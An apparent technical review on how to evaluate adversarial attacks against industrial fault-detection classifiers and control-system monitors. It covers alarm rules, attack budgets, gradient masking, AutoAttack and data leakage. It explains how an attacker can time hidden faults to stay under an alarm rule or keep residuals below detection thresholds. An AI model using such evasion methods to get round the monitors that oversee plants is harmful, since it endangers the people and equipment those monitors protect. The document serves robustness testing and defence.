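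Evaluators need to measure, for each type of machine, both how often an attack hides a fault and how often it fakes one. A damaged bearing adds impacts to a machine's sound, which may make faults harder to hide than to fake. Consistent with this, the random forest that Habibollahi Najaf Abadi attacked labelled almost no faulty windows normal. But Champneys and colleagues hid structural damage as easily as they faked it.

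An intruder can also raise so many false alarms that staff ignore the monitor, and then damage a machine. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) shows that an attacker can deliberately trigger false alarms in intrusion detectors on industrial networks, and reports that earlier work had only made such detectors miss attacks.

### From wrong windows to a missing alarm

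Planners rarely stop a machine because of one window. Suppose the mill raises an alarm when at least 3 of the last 5 windows carry a fault label, and the classifier misses each faulty window with probability 0.3. If the errors are independent, the chance that five windows from a faulty motor produce no alarm is the chance of two or fewer fault labels:

0.3⁵ + 5 · 0.7 · 0.3⁴ + 10 · 0.7² · 0.3³ ≈ 0.163

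The rule therefore reduces the chance of a miss from 30% to 16.3%. It reduces false alarms even more. If the classifier mislabels 5% of normal windows, five windows from a healthy motor raise an alarm about 0.12% of the time. The next five windows also give another chance to detect a missed fault. The chance of missing it in both sets is 0.163², or about 2.7%. After six sets, or five hours, the chance of having missed it every time is about 2 in 100,000.

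A sustained attack undermines this calculation, because successive windows from one bearing resemble each other and an attack that succeeds on one is likely to succeed on the next. In the extreme case, the attack hides the fault in every window from 30% of the faulty bearings and in no windows from the other 70%. The classifier still misses 30% of faulty windows, but the alarm rule now misses 30% of the faults, whether after five windows or after a month.

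An intruder who knows the alarm rule can hide three faulty windows, let the next two through and repeat the pattern. Any five consecutive windows then contain exactly two fault labels, so the alarm never sounds. A tester would record a misclassification rate of 60% on the faulty windows, although the fault would go completely undetected.

Most of the attack studies in the earlier sections report rates over single windows, which aren't enough to work out how many faults would go unnoticed. To count those faults, an evaluator has to run the attack on whole recordings, from the start of each fault, with the plant's alarm rule applied.

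### How long the fault stays hidden

Even when the alarm does sound, the attack may have delayed it. With the same rule, independent errors and a window every ten minutes, the average time from the start of the fault to the alarm is:

| Share of faulty windows labelled normal | Average time to the alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 32 minutes |
| 30% | 45 minutes |
| 70% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 41 hours |

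The delay grows unevenly. An attack that raises the share of missed windows from 5% to 30% adds 13 minutes to the delay, while one that raises it from 70% to 90% adds 38 hours. Two classifiers at the lower end of the table may therefore be almost equally safe even if their accuracy differs a lot. Under a sustained attack, errors come in runs, so some faults would take much longer to detect than these averages.

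Whether 41 hours is too long depends on the machine. A bearing may run for weeks after the first pit appears, but an overheating chemical reactor may leave operators only minutes to respond. A measure of harm therefore has to account for how fast the damage grows.

### The damage an undetected attacker can do

Research on control systems offers such a measure. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) considers an attacker who creates the dangerous condition himself by feeding false readings or commands to the plant. The paper's detectors predict the next sensor reading from a model of the process and compare it with the actual reading, rather than naming faults. The difference is the residual, r.

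A stateless test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold τ. A stateful test also remembers smaller differences. The version that Urbina and colleagues use, called CUSUM, keeps a running total:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + rₖ − δ)

The small allowance δ stops the total S from growing in normal operation. When S exceeds τ, the test raises an alarm and resets S to zero.

They tried both tests on a room-sized water treatment plant that adds acid to keep the pH near 7. If the pH drops below 5, the water damages membranes, pipes and sensor probes. They first falsified the pH reading so that the acid pump kept running, and both tests detected the attack. They then made the pump stay on after it was commanded to switch off, while reporting that it was off, and only the stateful test detected this. The stateful test also detected several random attacks, so its detection rate was 100%.

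An attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold can always stay just below the threshold, so the test's detection rate is 0% whatever the threshold. Urbina and colleagues concluded that the detection rate is not a useful metric against such an attacker, and that evaluators should measure how much damage the attacker can do undetected.

They plot this as a curve with one point for each threshold. The horizontal axis shows the average time between false alarms, which they estimate by running the plant without attacks and dividing the duration by the number of alarms. The vertical axis shows the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, such as the fall in pH per minute. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets an undetected attacker cause a larger deviation, so it generally moves the point to the right and upwards. A plant manager can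 pick the interval between false alarms that the staff can tolerate and read off the damage that remains possible. At that interval, the detector with the lower curve is better.

Time between false alarms is easier to interpret than a false alarm rate. The mill's 60 motors produce 8,640 windows a day, so a rate of 0.1%, which sounds harmless, would mean between eight and nine false alarms daily.

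The stateful test nearly always gave the lower curve. To see why in a simplified case, suppose a tank overflows once the true level is 300 mm above the reported one, τ is 10 mm, and each prediction starts from the last reported value. Against the stateless test, the attacker can add an error of 10 mm at every reading, so causing an overflow takes 30 readings. Against CUSUM with δ = 2 mm, the attacker can add 12 mm at the first reading but only 2 mm at each later one, so it takes 145.

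On the real tank, where the margin was also 0.3 m, Urbina and colleagues launched 20 undetected attacks that lasted about 40 minutes each. With the stateless test, they could prevent an overflow only by accepting many false alarms. With the stateful test, no water spilled at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes. That interval is uncertain because they measured it in an eight-hour run, which would contain only about three false alarms. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 13 hours.

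A better model of the process also limited the damage. With the most detailed of three pH models, the attacker needed more than 5 minutes to bring the pH below 5, compared with less than 3 minutes with the other two. But the curves for these models cover only settings that produce a false alarm about every two minutes or more often, and no control room would keep a monitor with so many false alarms.

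Damage also depends on equipment that a detector test would leave out. In a simulated power grid, an attacker who took over the actuators could hold the frequency away from 60 Hz if the controller responded only to the current error. When the controller also responded to the accumulated error, it brought the frequency back, although the temporary deviation could be large. False sensor readings did lasting harm with either controller.

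Urbina and colleagues acknowledge a practical difficulty with the method. Data from a working plant give the most reliable count of false alarms, but nobody can safely attack such a plant to measure the damage. Evaluators can run any attack in a simulation, but the count of false alarms is less realistic, so they may need both sources of data.

They also let designers choose another measure of harm for the vertical axis, such as lost product quality. For a condition monitoring classifier, it could be the longest time an attacker can hide a growing fault. The attacker would still have full knowledge, as in a worst-case test, but the result would be in hours or euros.

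### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article names adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate, but it sets no maximum misclassification rate and prescribes no budget or attack for the test. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* guide points out that the act doesn't clearly define the three terms. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* guide leaves to case-by-case assessment whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use and whether the robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios.

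One clause of Article 15 supports measuring harm, because it allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. A switch that stops an overheating motor could therefore count towards compliance, even though it doesn't correct the classifier's errors.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Annex III includes critical infrastructure, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

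For machinery, the regulation went further and removed the direct application of Article 15. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) adds that the Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, and that harmonised standards on AI under it were not yet available in August 2026. Article 15 does not set an acceptable misclassification rate, and the machinery requirements that will replace it are still to come.

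Many condition monitoring classifiers may fall outside the high-risk rules. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Under a recital, a system intended only for purposes such as efficiency or performance optimisation has no safety function. The second half of the definition could still cover a classifier sold for scheduling maintenance if a missed fault could wreck a machine or injure someone. A manufacturer therefore has to work out what a missed fault would do to know which rules apply.

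### Whose costs should count

The obvious objection is that the same fault costs different plants different amounts. A seized bearing that costs the paper mill €50,000 may cost almost nothing on a pump with a spare. Researchers who use the CWRU bearing data have no production losses to count. If they each chose their own cost figures, nobody could compare their results, and a vendor could choose figures that made a weak product look strong. A misclassification rate at a stated ε can at least be compared between papers that use the same data and attack.

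Proponents can reply that researchers don't have to set the cost of each type of error. They can publish the full confusion matrix for an attack aimed at hiding faults and another for one aimed at raising false alarms, and each plant can apply its own costs. A rough ratio is often enough. A manager choosing between classifiers C and D needs to know only whether a missed fault costs more or less than 180 false alarms. Alarm rules also differ between plants, so researchers would also have to publish the labels in time order to let others calculate delays.

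Comparing classifiers by cost works less well for disasters. If a missed fault could kill someone, few engineers would offset that risk against savings on needless inspections. They would first set a limit, for example that an attack within the budget may hide at most 1 fault in 1,000, and then compare costs only among the classifiers that meet it. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier meets this limit, an evaluator would have to attack about 3,000 independent faults and fail to hide any of them. The CWRU recordings yield thousands of windows, but they come from a small number of damaged bearings, and all the windows from one bearing count as a single fault.

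## How strong the test attack should be

All four views need a test that disturbs the classifier's input, and the result depends on how strong the disturbance is. An attack can be strong because it makes large changes, or because it searches thoroughly for the most damaging small ones. Published comparisons often vary both at once. For example, Chen and Yan's PGD attack took more steps than their FGSM attack and also made much larger changes.

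An evaluator can have good reason to limit the size of the changes an attack makes to the input, for example if an alarm would catch anything larger. It is harder to defend a limit on how many steps the attack can take to search for those changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that few realistic intruders could compute 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000.

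### Six attacks on three networks

Pozdnyakov and colleagues varied both the size of the changes and how the attack searched for them. They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network and a temporal convolutional network (TCN) on data from the Tennessee Eastman process.

| Network | How it reads a window | Weights | Passes through the training data | Clean accuracy |
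| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP | As one list of 1,664 numbers | 3,452,949 | 20 | 88.7% |
| GRU | Step by step, carrying information forward | 204,565 | 5 | 90.7% |
| TCN | With filters that slide along the time axis | 151,935 | 10 | 89.9% |

The MLP has exactly the number of weights that a network with 1,664 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 21 outputs would have. So it seems to have distinguished 21 states, even though the 28 fault types and the normal state add up to 29. Guessing among 21 states would be right about 5% of the time.

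They attacked each network with FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and FGSM on a surrogate, shifting each reading by at most ε. They also used random noise and DeepFool. The random noise shifts every reading by +ε or −ε with equal probability. DeepFool treats the boundary to the nearest wrong state as flat, steps towards it and repeats.

The budget ε rose from 0.015 to 0.3 standard deviations in steps of 0.015. They repeated the attacks on networks with five defences and a combination of two of them:

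- Adversarial training used PGD inputs with budgets from the whole range.
- An autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise, cleaned each window before classification.
- Quantisation rounded every reading to one of 32 levels.
- Gradient regularisation penalised a network in training if its output changed quickly in the direction of the gradient.
- Distillation trained a second network on softened outputs of the first.
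- The combination joined quantisation with adversarial training on FGSM inputs at ε = 0.1. Its results suggest that they used 256 levels for the final comparison.

The defence settings were chosen on the TCN alone, because it runs fastest, and then applied to all three networks. The other two might have done better with their own settings.

### One budget can't rank the defences

The MLP had these accuracies under FGSM:

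| Defence | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.12 | ε = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 46% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 77% | 77% | 76% | 74% |
| Autoencoder | 76% | 75% | 74% | 70% | 53% |
| Quantisation | 82% | 80% | 63% | 46% | 19% |
| Gradient regularisation | 79% | 64% | 49% | 42% | 34% |
| Distillation | 89% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Combination | 83% | 82% | 83% | 84% | 84% |

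Quantisation beats adversarial training by 5 points at an attack budget of ε = 0.015 but loses by 55 points at ε = 0.30, with the ranking reversing near 0.035. From 0.12 upwards, the quantised network does worse than the undefended one. A vendor of either defence could therefore truthfully report that its product is better by choosing a budget that favours it.

The spacing of the levels helps explain the collapse. If the 32 levels cover about ten standard deviations, they are about 0.3 apart. A shift of 0.015 moves about one reading in 20 to a different level, while a shift of 0.3 moves nearly all of them.

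However, rounding does not weaken a small attack on average, because each reading that changes level jumps by the full 0.3. In the toy classifier from the first section, about 83 of the 1,664 values would jump, lowering the total by 83 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 2.5, the same amount as without rounding. The protection at 0.015 therefore probably comes more from retraining the network on coarse data than from the rounding itself.

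A curve of accuracy against ε lets readers see where the ranking changes. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a test framework for detectors of epileptic seizures in brain signals, produces such a curve for every attack and disturbance instead of a single verdict of robust or not robust. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack always succeeds. The curve for the adversarially trained MLP stops at 74% accuracy, so it doesn't show a plant owner how large an attack would break that network.

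### From ε to sensor units

An ε of 0.3 standard deviations tells an instrument engineer little until somebody converts it into kilopascals or degrees. Here are three sensors with invented but plausible values:

| Sensor | Standard deviation | Shift at ε = 0.05 | Shift at ε = 0.3 | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor pressure | 20 kPa | 1 kPa | 6 kPa | 4 kPa |
| Reactor temperature | 0.5 °C | 0.025 °C | 0.15 °C | 0.3 °C |
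| Feed flow | 2 m³/h | 0.1 m³/h | 0.6 m³/h | 0.2 m³/h |

At ε = 0.3, the temperature shift is half of what a badly calibrated thermometer could cause by itself, while the flow shift is three times the meter's error. One value of ε is thus a mild test for one sensor and a severe one for another. An evaluator can give each sensor its own limit instead:

|x'ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ εⱼ for every reading of sensor j

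The choice of data used to compute the standard deviation also matters. Suppose the pressure has a standard deviation of 4 kPa in normal operation and 20 kPa once the faults are included. An ε of 0.3 based on all the data allows a shift of 6 kPa, which is 1.5 times the normal standard deviation and might be visible on a trend line. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) avoids this ambiguity for vibration signals by stating noise as 0.1 to 2 times the standard deviation in normal operation. The ranking of methods there also depended on the noise level. At the highest level, a method called ADANN scored 0.712 and fell behind the related DANN, which scored 0.785.

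Engineers who work with vibration are more used to signal-to-noise ratios. FGSM shifts every reading by exactly ε if no gradient is zero, so for a signal with standard deviation s the ratio is

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(s / ε)

For standardised data, s is 1, so an ε of 0.015 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 36.5 dB, 0.05 to 26 dB and 0.3 to 10.5 dB. Random noise at 10.5 dB reduced the undefended MLP's accuracy to 50%. The bearing network of Ren and colleagues was far more accurate under noise about 70 times as powerful, but unlike the MLP, it had been trained on noisy signals.

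*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) attacks classifiers that recognise people and their activities from radio signals, and sets its budgets directly as ratios of 40, 20, 10 and 5 dB. At these budgets, an attack that shifted every value equally would shift each one by 1%, 10%, 32% and 56% of a standard deviation, respectively. But the ratio, like a Euclidean distance, does not show how an attack spreads its changes.

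### Scaling each window separately

Some programs scale each window by its own standard deviation, so the same ε allows different physical changes in different windows. Suppose a healthy bearing's vibration has a standard deviation of 0.05 g (g is the acceleration of gravity) and a damaged one's has 0.5 g. At ε = 0.05, the attack can change readings from the healthy bearing by up to 0.0025 g and readings from the damaged one by up to 0.025 g.

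If the whole dataset shared one scale, based on a standard deviation of 0.3 g, the limit would be 0.015 g for both bearings. That is 30% of the healthy bearing's standard deviation but only 3% of the damaged one's. Scaling by window therefore gives the attacker more room to hide a fault and less to fake one. Two laboratories with the same recordings, network and ε could disagree about which error is easier to cause if they scaled the data differently.

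A common scale suits an intruder who adds a sound or voltage of limited strength, because that strength doesn't grow with bearing damage. A limit in decibels has the same problem as ε if the evaluator calculates the limit separately for each window.

Scaling to a fixed range is even more sensitive to outliers. Lee and colleagues scaled their bearing windows to between −1 and 1. If they scaled each window separately, one spike twice as high as the usual peak would double the physical change that ε = 0.1 allows in that window.

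It also matters whether the test applies the attack before or after scaling. An intruder alters the raw signal, which the plant's software then scales. If the software subtracts each window's mean, it removes any constant offset the intruder added. An attack on the scaled data can include such an offset, even though it could not reach the classifier in the plant.

### Where to set the limit

Pozdnyakov and colleagues limited the attack strength to 0.3 because neither people nor automatic detectors should notice the attack. They add that the right range depends on a plant's other defences and is open to discussion. An evaluator could base the limit on the sensors' noise, their calibration error, the plant's alarms or what is physically possible.

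Sensor noise is a reasonable starting point for the attack limits, because a single reading that moves by less than the noise looks ordinary. *Quantifying Normal Operation*, a blog post about the fault-free Tennessee Eastman data, notes that some sensors are noisier than others, which again favours separate limits. But a steady shift smaller than the noise can still show up in an average. If 32 readings all move up by one standard deviation of the noise, their mean moves by 5.7 times its standard error. Limits set from the simulator may also not suit a real plant, since *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) finds that such simulators don't reproduce the noise in real plants.

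Calibration error works better as a minimum for attack strength. A classifier that fails when a thermometer is 0.3 °C off will eventually fail without an attack, so every test should include shifts at least that large. *Cyber-Resilient Fault Diagnosis Methodology in Inverter-Based Resource-Dominated Microgrids with Single-Point Measurement* (2025) describes its disturbances in terms a technician could check. It adds a 10% offset, adds noise of 5% of the nominal value, or replaces a fifth of the samples with stale ones. It also trains its network against PGD at ε = 0.1, a value a technician would have to convert before checking it.

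An attack that only has to avoid setting off alarms can change a reading by far more than one that has to stay within the noise. Suppose the reactor normally runs at 2,700 kPa, the alarm sounds at 2,900, and a fault has pushed the pressure to 2,890. An intruder can replace that reading with 2,700, a change of 190 kPa or 9.5 standard deviations, without setting off the alarm. Only a check for sudden jumps or a comparison with another sensor would force the intruder to make smaller changes. A test that stops at 0.3 standard deviations is therefore far too weak for this plant.

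Physical limits depend on the process. *CITADEL*, a study of jamming detectors, sets its largest budget at the variation observed in the radio channel, because larger changes would stand out from legitimate ones. For a classifier whose inputs include valve positions or other settings, the limit must also stay below the point where the changes turn a fault into a truly normal state.

These limits can differ by a factor of 30 or more for a single sensor, which is another reason to publish the whole curve. The evaluator can mark the calibration error and the alarm threshold on the horizontal axis, and the operator of a plant with better alarms can read the curve at a different point.

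### When the attack loses its way

Distillation looks like the best defence in the FGSM results, with 88% at every budget from 0.03 upwards. But FGSM was largely failing to find the changes that would have fooled the network. These are the MLP's accuracies under all six attacks at ε = 0.30:

| Defence | Random noise | FGSM | Surrogate FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
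| None | 50% | 46% | 31% | 46% | 24% | 24% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 74% | 76% | 74% | 72% | 71% |
| Autoencoder | 73% | 53% | 51% | 56% | 75% | 53% |
| Quantisation | 51% | 19% | 43% | 20% | 77% | 82% |
| Gradient regularisation | 72% | 34% | 39% | 31% | 20% | 18% |
| Distillation | 50% | 88% | 31% | 88% | 67% | 24% |
| Combination | 62% | 84% | 52% | 44% | 78% | 48% |

Random noise lowered the distilled network's accuracy far more than FGSM and PGD did, even though both attacks had full access to the model. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 24%, the same as for the network with no defence. Pozdnyakov and colleagues say that distillation masks gradients but leaves other attacks effective.

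A formula for the gradient helps to explain the failure. The classifier turns its scores z into probabilities p, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct state y. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give its gradient as

∇ₓ loss = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ, summed over the wrong states i

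If the classifier is almost certain of the correct state, p_y − 1 and every other pᵢ are close to zero. The computer may then round the whole gradient to exactly zero, leaving FGSM and PGD with no direction to follow.

Distillation makes such certainty likely. It usually divides the scores by a constant T during training but not afterwards. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used T = 100 for the TCN. A lead of 4 in the divided scores then becomes a lead of 400 in use, which gives a rival state a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic, that rounds to zero. The network can still be easy to fool with a shift of 0.3, but its gradient no longer indicates which shift would work.

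Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on an image classifier whose gradient was zero for almost every input value. PGD achieved very little against it, but the same attack worked much better after they divided all the scores by a constant, which changes no label.

The undefended MLP may have a milder form of the problem. Its accuracy under PGD stays at 46% from ε = 0.09 to 0.30, yet the surrogate attack, which has no access to its gradient, reduces it to 31%. FGSM and PGD therefore missed many damaging inputs. Twenty passes through the training data may have made this large network overconfident. (The DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner results for the undefended MLP are identical at all 11 published budgets, so one set may be a copying error.)

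### How evaluators check an attack

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence had claimed. They also list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
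- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Random changes within the budget fool the model where the gradient attack fails.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs.

The distilled MLP shows the second, third and fourth signs clearly. The adversarially trained MLP shows no comparable sign, since its accuracy stays between 71% and 77% under every attack. Athalye and colleagues also found no masking in the main form of adversarial training they examined. No published budget was large enough to test the fifth sign on any of these networks.

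The fourth sign also helps readers find misprints. The quantised MLP's accuracy under PGD is 53% at ε = 0.09, 74% at 0.12 and 38% at 0.15. The 74% is almost certainly an error.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of attack steps. If this fools more inputs, the original attack stopped too early. They recommend starting the search from at least ten random points and testing a new attack on a model known to be weak. They warn against relying on FGSM alone, which its inventors never meant as a strong test, and against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it.

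The classifier that combined quantisation with adversarial training on FGSM inputs kept 84% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.30, but PGD reduced it to 44%. Specht and Otto also trained and tested CyberProtect with FGSM, so their 80% is weak evidence of how the retrained network would perform under PGD.

No single attack can replace these checks. At ε = 0.30, PGD was the strongest attack on the undefended GRU and left it at 14%, while the Carlini–Wagner attack was the strongest on the undefended TCN and left it at 19%. On the quantised MLP, the Carlini–Wagner attack had almost no effect, but FGSM severely degraded its performance.

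Evaluators therefore run several different attacks and count a window as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting this way for each input because different attacks can succeed on different inputs. The adversarially trained MLP has 77% accuracy under the mildest of six attacks and 71% under the strongest. Relative to the mildest, the six attacks added 0, 3, 1, 3, 5 and 6 percentage points of error. If none of them corrected a wrong label and the added errors all fell on different windows, accuracy under the combined count would be 59%. The published averages are not enough to determine where it lies between 59% and 71%.

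The five warning signs don't always reveal a weak evaluation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the signs aren't a conclusive test. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test. The evaluator modifies the defended model so that some inputs within the budget are known to fool it, then runs the attack. If the attack doesn't find them, its failure on the original model is little evidence of robustness. This test could have exposed 11 of 13 weak evaluations in published papers.

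### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. The evaluator examines why the usual attacks fail against that defence and changes them accordingly. Athalye and colleagues describe three cases of such failure, all of which can occur in condition monitoring.

Rounding is the first. A tiny change usually leaves a rounded value where it was, so the exact gradient is zero. The attacker runs the complete classifier f(g(x)), including the rounding g, but leaves out the rounding when computing the gradient:

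∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ f, evaluated at g(x)

This works because g(x) is close to x. Pozdnyakov and colleagues presumably did something similar, since FGSM could hardly have reduced the quantised MLP to 19% with a gradient of zero. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for very small changes, and rounding probably erased many of them. An adapted version would search for the smallest change that still works after rounding.

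In the second case, a defence adds random noise to the input before classifying it, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws and follows the average. An evaluator would need this attack if the plant runs a smoothed classifier that takes its vote over too few noisy copies of the input.

In the third case, the gradient vanishes or grows without limit as it passes through a long computation, such as a defence that repeatedly cleans the signal. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the cleaning steps.

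Designing an attack for every defence takes skill and time. Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with steps of 2ε, automatically halve them when progress slows and return to the most damaging input found so far. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth tries random changes, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradient.

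One of the PGD versions also replaces the usual loss. In its simplest form, the new loss is

−(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so overconfidence alone can't mask its gradient. One image classifier had 89% accuracy under the PGD version with the usual loss but 0% under the version with the new loss. The latter version would probably also have broken the distilled MLP.

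Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published image classifiers without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had claimed, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. One classifier had a published accuracy under attack of 52%. AutoAttack's third attack had no effect on this classifier, but the query attack reduced its accuracy to 20%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%.

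AutoAttack needs some adjustment for industrial data. Croce and Hein tested it on images with values between 0 and 1, whereas standardised sensor readings can be negative or well above 1. The new loss needs at least three states, and AutoAttack's version, which aims for a chosen wrong label, needs four. A detector that only separates normal from faulty windows therefore needs a different loss. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim it always finds the worst case.

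Researchers still follow this advice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the checklist by Carlini and colleagues and runs AutoAttack at several budgets. An attack's strength also depends on its implementation, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, a standard procedure for finding the implementations that come closest to a model's worst case. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, no single procedure yet detects masked gradients in every kind of system. It also reports a benchmark of 16 models, with nine attacks at 20 strengths each, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below chance even where average accuracy across attacks had improved.

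Defences that were not tested against adaptive attacks have a poor record. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts over 50 published defences that adaptive attacks later bypassed. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) also finds that some defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data had looked effective because researchers tested them with fixed attacks and settings. A broken defence may still have some value. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticises the original evaluations of the defences it attacks, but allows that some of the techniques used in those defences may improve robustness.

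An adaptive attack also has to target every component between the sensor and the alarm. In CITADEL, one component classifies known kinds of jamming and another measures how unusual the signal looks. When the attack used its whole budget to make the signal look ordinary, the first component still classified every sample as an attack. Splitting the budget between the two components weakened the attack on each. The query attack described earlier targeted the complete system and evaded it more often.

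For the Tennessee Eastman classifiers, nobody seems to have published results for AutoAttack or for attacks adapted to each defence. Pozdnyakov and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could run both on the same networks.

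## What data the test should use

Even a thorough attack gives a misleading misclassification rate if the test windows are near-copies of windows the classifier trained on. This problem, called leakage, happens often in bearing diagnosis, where researchers divide the windows from one recording between the training set and the test set. These windows share the same bearing, mounting and background noise, so a network can score 100% by matching the bearing to its label, without having learned what a fault looks like.

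### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, describe two levels of leakage between training and test sets. The first occurs when windows from the same recording appear in both sets. The second occurs when the sets contain different recordings of the same bearing, for example when a network trains on a bearing at three motor loads and is tested on it at a fourth. Their remedy is a bearing-wise split, which puts all the data from one bearing in the same set.

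They illustrate the problem with simulated data from 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features carry weak information about the fault, and each bearing also has its own strong feature that is unrelated to its condition. A classifier that relies on the three fault features can be right at most 90.3% of the time. Logistic regression, which weighs all the features together, exceeded that limit on new samples from the training bearings because it had memorised those bearings. On new bearings, a small decision tree did better than logistic regression once there were at least four training bearings, so leakage had also made the worse model look better.

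Vieira and colleagues also examined 18 papers from 2025. The data was divided at random in eight of them and by operating condition in nine, and one didn't specify the method. Seventeen of the 18 reported scores above 97%.

### One network, several test sets

Using different bearings for training and testing removes the leakage, but it also leaves fewer bearings to train on, and either change could lower the score. To separate the two effects, Vieira and colleagues kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test set. They used WDCNN, a convolutional network that had also been attacked by Chen and Yan and by Lee and colleagues.

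The results are in macro AUROC, which is the AUROC averaged over the fault types. For each type of fault, the network gives every window a score, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen window with the fault scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

The experiment used three datasets. The University of Ottawa's has 20 bearings, each recorded when healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged. From Paderborn University's data they took six healthy bearings and 11 that had worn out in accelerated life tests, and from the CWRU data nine damaged bearings. With the raw signal as input, the scores were:

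| Source of the test windows | Ottawa | Paderborn | CWRU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New bearings | 87% | 54% | 63% |
| Training bearings at another load, speed or severity | 90% | 87% | 100% |
| Training bearings, repeat measurement | – | 99% | – |
| Unused part of the training recordings | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The Ottawa score in the second row rose by only 3 points, partly because only some of the test windows came from training bearings. On the CWRU data, each network trained on three recordings, one per fault type, and still made no errors on the same bearings under other loads. Vieira and colleagues report p-values below one in ten million, which are too low because many of the runs share bearings. But gaps of 37 points on CWRU and 33 or more on Paderborn are unlikely to be due to chance.

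They then tuned the models and tested them on 100 bearing-wise splits per dataset, adding a fourth dataset of 33 bearings from Hanoi University of Science and Technology (HUST). The random forest used features that engineers had chosen by hand:

| Data | Best WDCNN | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ottawa | 93.1% | 85.6% |
| Paderborn | 79.6% | 69.8% |
| CWRU | 74.5% | 85.1% |
| HUST | 76.9% | 80.5% |

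On the CWRU data, a random forest that caught 90% of inner-race faults also flagged 27% of the windows without one. At the same detection rate, the false alarm rate was 35% for ball faults and 42% for outer-race faults, far too high for a control room. On the Ottawa data, training on more bearings raised the network's scores even when the total number of samples stayed the same, so extra windows from the same bearings are no substitute for more bearings.

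Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026), in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, found a similar contrast using the macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for each state. A network scored 1.000 on the CWRU data when only the motor load changed, but 0.326 on Paderborn bearings it had never seen. They call the benchmark leakage-safe because no recording appears in both the training and test sets, but the load test uses the same bearings in both, which Vieira and colleagues would count as leakage. The 0.326 score comes from only four bearings, one per state.

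However, the Paderborn dataset's creators reported 98.3% accuracy when training and testing on different bearings, and a few later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results.

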